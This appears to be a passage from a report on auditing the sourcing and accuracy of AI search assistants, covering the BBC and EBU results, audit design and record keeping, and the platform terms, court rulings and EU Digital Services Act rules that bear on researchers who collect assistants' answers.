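In the BBC's two rounds, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 answers in December 2024 to 37% of 237 in May and June 2025. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If the answers were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be 6 to 22 percentage points. If the four assistants' answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to 4 to 24 points.

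The improvement varied by criterion. Significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, but the interval for this difference includes zero. Problems with context fell from 22% to 13%, and problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Most of the clear improvement was therefore in criteria that depend heavily on a journalist's judgement.

At least four things besides better models could have contributed:

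- **Questions.** The second round included the 30 core questions of the EBU study, which favoured widely covered stories. Assistants may find these easier.
- **Product tier.** The BBC tested ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro in the first round and free versions in the second. If the paid products were better, the real improvement was larger than 14 points. But in the Tow Center's test, paid versions gave more wrong answers than free ones, so the direction is uncertain.
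- **Rating.** The EBU acknowledges small differences in method and definitions. The journalists may also have become stricter or more lenient.
- **Refusals.** The assistants declined 13 questions in the first round and one in the second. Such questions may be unusually difficult, which would have made the second round slightly harder.

ChatGPT ran GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve. Gemini's rate of significant accuracy issues fell from 46% to 25%, the largest improvement of the four assistants. Better models may explain part of the overall fall, but the data can't separate their effect from that of other factors.

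A steady rate of sourcing issues can also hide a change in the kinds of issues. The number of answers with no direct link to a source fell from 25 in the first round, mostly from Gemini, to one in the second. Yet Gemini's rate of significant sourcing issues stayed at about 47%, so other sourcing faults must have replaced the missing links.

The BBC could have tested one of these explanations with little extra work by mixing some of the first round's answers into the second round and having the journalists rate them all with the dates removed.

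### A procedure for separating the causes

1. Keep a fixed core of questions, for example 100, and update the answer key whenever the facts change.
2. Add fresh questions in every round, using a selection rule written in advance. They keep the audit relevant and can reveal whether the core has become unusually easy.
3. When a new version comes out and the old one is still available, send both the same questions at the same moment.
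4. Have the new raters score a random sample of old answers, mixed with the new ones and checked against the saved copies of the cited pages.
5. Keep a control series, a measurement that should not move unless one particular thing has changed. For example, an auditor could give every new model the same saved search results, so that changes on the web can't affect its answers.

Suppose an audit in March finds a sourcing fault in 30% of answers, and one in November finds 20%. The auditor can divide the fall into three parts:

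| Answers | Raters | Answers with a fault | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, March | March | 30% | |
| The same saved answers | November | 27% | 3 points, from rating |
| Old version, November | November | 24% | 3 points, from the web and the news |
| New version, November | November | 20% | 4 points, from the new version |

Without the two middle rows, the auditor might have credited the company with the whole 10 points. The third row assumes that the company has not quietly altered the old version. Measuring the parts of a change takes more data than detecting the whole change. With 80% power, 290 independent answers per round are enough to distinguish 30% from 20%, but distinguishing 24% from 20% takes about 1,700 answers from each version, or fewer if both versions get the same questions.

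Old versions often remain available only through an API, and differences between versions found there may not apply to the website. To detect changes on the website, the auditor can ask the core questions every day around the release. If results for many unrelated topics change on the same day, an update is a much more likely cause than the news.

A regular series also needs a rule for when a change counts. Suppose an assistant usually fails on 20% of 100 questions a week, and differences between questions account for 60% of the variance. The standard error is 4 points with new questions every week, but 2.5 with a fixed core, because the questions' difficulty no longer varies from week to week. An alarm set at three standard errors would go off at 32% with new questions and at about 28% with fixed ones. Either alarm would go off by chance about once in 370 weeks.

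### What to save

None of this works if the auditor has kept only the scores. Each run needs a record with the following items:

| Item | Why a later auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Time, with the time zone | To match the answer with a news event or an update |
| Visible model label and product tier | To separate versions, and free products from paid ones |
| Account and settings | To know whether memory or an earlier chat could have affected the answer |
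| Place and language | To repeat the request under the same conditions |
| Question and full answer, including refusals and errors | To score the answer again under a different rule |
| Screenshot | To see what the reader saw, including where each link appeared |
| Complete address of every link | To check whether it worked and led to the right page |
| Copy of each cited page | To judge support after the page has changed or disappeared |

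Scarso and colleagues followed much of this practice on the websites. They used two accounts per model in different browsers, cleared the stored browsing data between sessions, opened a new chat for every run and archived screenshots. An audit of sources needs more than screenshots, because a screenshot may show only a publisher's name where the link leads to a specific article.

Auditors should immediately save the cited pages and each publisher's robots.txt file. Suppose an assistant writes "three weeks" when the Ellery ferry operator's page says "at least three weeks". If the operator changes the page to "three weeks" the next morning, a rater who opens the live page will wrongly conclude that the assistant quoted it correctly.

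## Platform terms, technical limits and legal protection for auditors

An audit that repeats the same questions every day for months is much easier to run with a program than by hand. Most AI search companies forbid such programs on their consumer websites, although they sell automated access through their APIs. An auditor who ignores the ban will most likely lose an account, but some companies have also gone to court over automated data collection.

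### What the terms allow

The main contracts are OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and, for Grok, the *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI. SpaceXSI's rule on bots is in its *Acceptable Use Policy*. Microsoft (2025) has separate terms for Copilot, and Google has general terms for all its services. Geeky Gadgets summarizes Perplexity's terms.

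| Company | Date of terms | Automated use of the consumer product | Exception an auditor might use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 January 2026 | No automated extraction of data or output | None for research |
| Anthropic | 8 October 2025 | No scraping, bots or scripts | An API key or explicit permission |
| Microsoft | 24 October 2025 | No bots or scrapers | None for research |
| SpaceXSI | 27 October 2026 | No unauthorized bots or scripts | Authorization from the company |
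| Google | 22 May 2024 | No automated access that violates robots.txt, which closes the search results pages to most crawlers | A programme through which eligible EU researchers can apply to collect limited public data |
| Perplexity | Secondhand summary, undated | No bots or scrapers | None mentioned |

Two of the companies restrict manual use too. Copilot is only for the user's "own personal use", and Perplexity reportedly applies a similar limit even to paying customers. Read literally, these rules could prohibit a journalist from typing 30 questions by hand for an article. Anthropic also forbids conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". An accurate audit showing that Claude invents links could fit that description, although enforcing the clause against the auditor would probably bring Anthropic more bad publicity than the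 audit did.

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI require accurate registration details and forbid account sharing. A sock puppet registered as an invented person, such as a farmer, would therefore breach their terms, while a second account in the auditor's own name is less clearly a breach. To test memory without inventing a person, auditors can register under their real name and change only the assistant's stored memories.

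Auditors who stay logged out may still be bound by a platform's terms. Microsoft's terms apply to people who use Copilot without an account, and under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, using the product is enough to form a contract. In January 2024, however, a California court held that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a company that collects web data for customers, from scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so it may not help an auditor of ChatGPT.

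The API is the simplest way to automate an audit without breaching the platform's terms. OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbid extracting data "other than as permitted through the APIs", and SpaceXSI's enterprise terms make API customers follow the same acceptable use policy as everyone else. But API answers can cite very different sources from those on the website.

### What a breach can lead to

Suspension is the most likely consequence. Microsoft can revoke access to Copilot without notice, and potentially to all its other services, so an auditor who uses a personal Microsoft account could lose their email as well. OpenAI's European terms, by contrast, require the company to act "reasonably and objectively", and it normally tries to give notice before closing an account. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and SpaceXSI all offer some form of appeal, but an auditor collecting data daily can't recover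 the days missed during a suspension, even if the appeal succeeds.

The best-known suspension of researchers involved New York University's Ad Observatory, which used volunteers rather than sock puppets. It asked them to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it closed their accounts, which also cut off their access to its official ad data. It cited users' privacy and its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied publicly that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook also objected that the extension collected data about people who had not consented, but the researchers said these were advertisers, whose names were already public.

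A company can also sue for breach of contract. OpenAI's US terms send most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, but OpenAI can still ask a court to stop unauthorized use. Its European terms leave disputes to the user's local courts. SpaceXSI requires most users to litigate in one of two Texas counties and Europeans to litigate in Ireland, but it can also sue Europeans where they live. Several of the contracts also contain an indemnity, which requires the user to cover the company's costs if someone else sues it over the user's conduct. OpenAI's indemnity applies to organizations, so a newsroom or university should have a lawyer read it before staff begin testing.

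### When breaking the rules is a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it an offence to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access, and it lets companies sue violators. For years researchers feared that breaking a website's terms could count as an offence.

Christian Sandvig, who co-wrote the paper that set out the five audit designs, challenged the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2016 with several colleagues. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, had worked on the Google study with Hannak. To look for discrimination, they planned to create fake job seekers and employers on recruitment websites, which the sites' terms prohibited. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court in Washington, DC held that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime under the act. It therefore dismissed the case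 without deciding whether the US constitution protects this kind of research. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a police officer who had searched a licence plate database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database for police work, and the court held that using it for an improper purpose did not exceed his authorized access. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but in a footnote it left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

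In 2022, in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court found that the hacking law probably does not apply to pages that anyone can open without a password. hiQ had scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors use fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. An auditor who scrapes a public page may therefore owe damages even if the scraping is not a crime.

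The risk rises once a company has told someone to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court held that a company broke the hacking law by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook sent it a formal letter withdrawing permission. An auditor who gets such a letter should stop collecting and get legal advice. Switching to another account would be much harder to defend than the original breach.

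US prosecutors are unlikely to bring charges over an ordinary audit. Since May 2022, Justice Department policy has been not to charge people merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites in breach of their terms. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and auditors elsewhere need advice on their own country's law.

### When a company sues over the findings

After Elon Musk bought X, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, published reports on hate speech on the platform. X sued the center in 2023, alleging that it had scraped posts in breach of X's terms and had used someone else's login to a data service. X sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising lost after the reports.

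Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. The contract claim failed largely because X could not recover damages for advertisers' reactions to what the center published, as opposed to how it collected the posts. The same reasoning would protect an auditor from a claim for lost customers, but not necessarily from one for harm that the collection itself caused, such as the cost of an overloaded server.

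The ruling also relied on a California law that lets judges quickly dismiss suits aimed at silencing speech. X has since moved disputes with its users to Texas. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, the center announced in November 2024 that it would leave X before the change took effect, and criticized the change as a way to steer cases towards favourable courts. Texas has a similar law, but the federal appeals court for the state has held that it doesn't apply in federal court. The choice of Texas matters for tests of Grok because SpaceXSI's terms also name Texas courts. X's own terms cover Grok on X, and have explicitly counted prompts and outputs as content since January 2026.

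### Buying answers from a search scraper

Some auditors pay a commercial service to collect answers, as Busch-Geertsema and colleagues did for *Ask Again*. This saves them from building the software but doesn't remove the legal question. Anthropic's terms, for example, also forbid helping another person to scrape Claude, and paying for scraping could count as helping.

Two recent US cases concern whether such services violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In December 2025, Google sued SerpApi, which sells Google search results to other companies, for allegedly bypassing SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking bots. A federal judge in California dismissed every claim on 20 July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). Search Engine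 Journal's *Court Dismisses Google’s DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* explains that public results containing no copyrighted content do not fall under the act just because Google blocks bots from them. The judge gave Google 21 days to amend a narrow part of the case about copyrighted images in its information panels. SerpApi (2026) welcomed the decision and said that researchers are among those who rely on access to public search results.

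A New York court ruled the other way in a related case. Reddit (2025) sued SerpApi, two other data collectors and Perplexity, alleging that the collectors took Reddit posts from Google's results after Reddit had blocked them from its own site. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court let most of the claims against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed, holding that CAPTCHAs and bot detection count as access controls even when any human visitor can see the same posts.

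The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Reddit's case is about written posts that copyright may protect, while Google's was mostly about results pages. They still differ on how much legal force to give a system that blocks bots and admits people. Neither ruling binds other courts, and Reddit has not won its case, since the New York court had to assume at this stage that Reddit's allegations were true.

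Reddit's lawsuit matters to auditors because it named a customer, Perplexity, as well as the companies that collected the data. A university that buys 5,000 AI Overviews is a much less attractive target than Perplexity, which allegedly used the posts in a commercial product. The university should still ask its supplier in writing how the supplier collects answers, whether it uses accounts, and who pays if a company sues. The first two answers also affect the audit's validity, because a sample is hard to interpret if nobody knows which accounts or locations produced it.

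### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, to give researchers data. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra obligations.

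Search Engine Journal, citing OpenAI's disclosures, reports that ChatGPT search has about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. It also reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which counts as a search engine because it answers queries partly by searching the web. Breaches of the act can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the designation doesn't seem to separate the product's functions. The duties clearly cover search. It is less certain whether they cover answers the model writes without searching, but OpenAI has to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one. The DSA names media pluralism among the risks, so they conclude that OpenAI should assess how its choice of sources affects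 publishers' visibility.

Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Vetted access, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers at universities and other research organizations, once a national regulator approves them |
| Which data | Whatever is publicly accessible in the product's interface | Internal data that the approved request specifies |
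| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | The same, and judging whether the company's countermeasures are adequate |
| Possible use in a sourcing audit | Answers and links as users see them | Search queries, pages retrieved but not cited, clicks to publishers |

Both groups must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. Vetted researchers must also publish their results free of charge.

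Neither provision mentions journalists. A reporter at a commercial newspaper would struggle to qualify for vetted access, because the employer's main purpose isn't research. The rule on public data is more open, and a nonprofit newsroom running a systematic study has a reasonable case under it. But the rule also requires independence from commercial interests, which is a difficulty for publishers because a newspaper that complains about lost traffic has a financial stake in the result. Working with a university is safer, provided that the university controls the research.

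Vetted auditors with access to OpenAI's logs could learn things that no outside test can reveal. They could base their weights on how often people ask about local news instead of guessing. They could also see whether the assistant found the Ellery Courier's ferry report and left it out, or never found it.

*Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, by the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, describes one of the first attempts to use these rules. In October 2025 the group requested internal data from Google on how AI Overviews affect traffic to other websites. It could do this because Google Search had been on the Commission's list since 2023. The group had reason to want a legal right to data because it had closed a study of Instagram in 2021 after Facebook objected to its browser extension.

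Public access is harder to define for assistants than for social networks, because ChatGPT writes an answer only when someone asks, while a post on X already exists. OpenAI could argue that answers to future questions are not data in its interface. A researcher could reply that anyone can obtain such answers, and that researchers could otherwise learn almost nothing about ChatGPT under the law. No court appears to have settled the question.

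If answers do count, OpenAI's ban on automated extraction may conflict with the act. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly on the grounds that X's terms stopped eligible researchers from collecting public data, including by scraping. A researcher who applies to OpenAI after the duties begin can use that decision as a good argument, but it does not permit researchers to start without applying.

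ChatGPT was the first AI assistant to be designated, as Burges Salmon notes. An auditor comparing it with Claude or Perplexity therefore can't assume the same right to data from all three.

### Why companies limit access, and the case for a safe harbour

The companies have real reasons for their limits. Bots use computing power that other customers need, and collecting conversations can expose private information. Competitors can train their own models on an assistant's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Marketers can also send thousands of questions to learn how to get a client's website into the answers.

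These four reasons apply only weakly to most audits. If each of ChatGPT's 159.1 million monthly search users in the EU asked just one question a month, 1,000 audit questions would add less than 0.001% to the total. An auditor who uses fresh accounts doesn't collect other people's conversations, and a thousand answers about ferries and tariffs would be of little use to a competitor. Manipulation is the strongest of the four reasons, because an audit and a marketing campaign can look identical to the company. Some of the studies of how sources vary came from people who sell visibility in AI search.

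A company can solve that problem by letting auditors identify themselves. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies make a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules on disclosing flaws and protecting privacy, and a technical commitment not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To prevent abuse of the technical commitment, an independent body such as a university could vet researchers in advance, or the company could review suspensions through a fair and open appeals process. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter.

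The technical promise matters more for a sourcing audit because suspension is the more likely penalty. Its drawback is that a company that knows which accounts belong to auditors could give them better answers than everyone else gets. Independent vetting would reduce this risk if the vetting body kept the account names secret until a dispute arose. The auditor could also enter a sample of the questions on the website by hand from ordinary accounts and check whether the results match.

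Companies have adopted only parts of the proposal. Several protect people who report security flaws, but a wrongly credited article is not a security flaw, and OpenAI's programme excluded the content of model answers when it began in 2023. SpaceXSI lets people test its safeguards if they have written consent or belong to an official "red team", a group authorized to attack a system to find weaknesses, so the company chooses who can audit it. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a broader commitment for AI research in January 2026, but the commitment protects researchers only from companies that adopt it.

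In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from the DMCA's ban on circumvention. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' terms and account bans, not from the DMCA. That was fair at the time, but it will be less accurate if courts outside New York also treat bot detection as an access control under the DMCA.

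### What the lawful routes cost

The table compares ways to collect 1,000 answers. It assumes that a person paid $20 an hour needs three minutes to submit a question and save the answer, and that panel members receive the $12 an hour used earlier. The costs exclude scoring.

| Route | Approximate cost | Main loss of validity |
|---|---|---|
| Manual collection on the website | 50 hours, or $1,000 | Small samples, with more time between runs |
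| API | Probably tens of dollars in fees | The sources may differ from those that users see |
| User donation | $600 for 100 people giving ten answers each, plus recruitment | Volunteers differ from other users and choose what to share |
| Vetted access | Staff time for the application and secure storage | The company prepares the data, and only designated services are covered |
| Agreement with the company | Staff time and legal fees | The company knows about the test and may influence it |

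Manual collection can be practical. Ten people could collect 1,000 answers in five hours each, and two of them could send the same question at the same moment to create a twin control. The 22 broadcasters in the EBU study gathered more than 2,700 answers. Manual collection doesn't suit an audit that needs 1,000 answers every day. If the terms limit a product to personal use, the auditor should ask the company for permission.

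Whether data donation complies with platform terms depends on how participants send their answers. An extension that copies answers automatically might breach OpenAI's ban on extraction, and the Ad Observatory shows that a platform may object even when volunteers consent. Participants can instead paste an answer themselves or use the product's own export function. People in the EU also have a legal right to a copy of their personal data.

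Data from the company can contain errors that an outsider can't see. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to researchers left out about half of its US users. An agreement can also limit an auditor's independence. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of a large study of the 2020 US election by academics and Meta, concluded that the project offered "independence by permission", because the outside researchers depended on Meta's staff to understand the data. An auditor with vetted access or an agreement should therefore collect a few hundred answers independently and check that they appear correctly in the company's records.

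An auditor who combines a large API sample with a small manual one to save money may get a less precise estimate than the manual sample alone would give. Suppose the auditor puts 2,000 questions to the API and finds a fault in 20% of answers, then asks 200 of the same questions by hand on the website. If those 200 have a fault rate of 26% on the website and 21% through the API, the auditor can add the 5-point difference to the API's overall rate and estimate 25% for the website. If API and website results are about equally variable, this estimate is more precise than one from the 200 manual answers alone only when the correlation between the two sets of results exceeds 0.5. For ChatGPT, the correlation may well be lower, because its API and website share so few sources.
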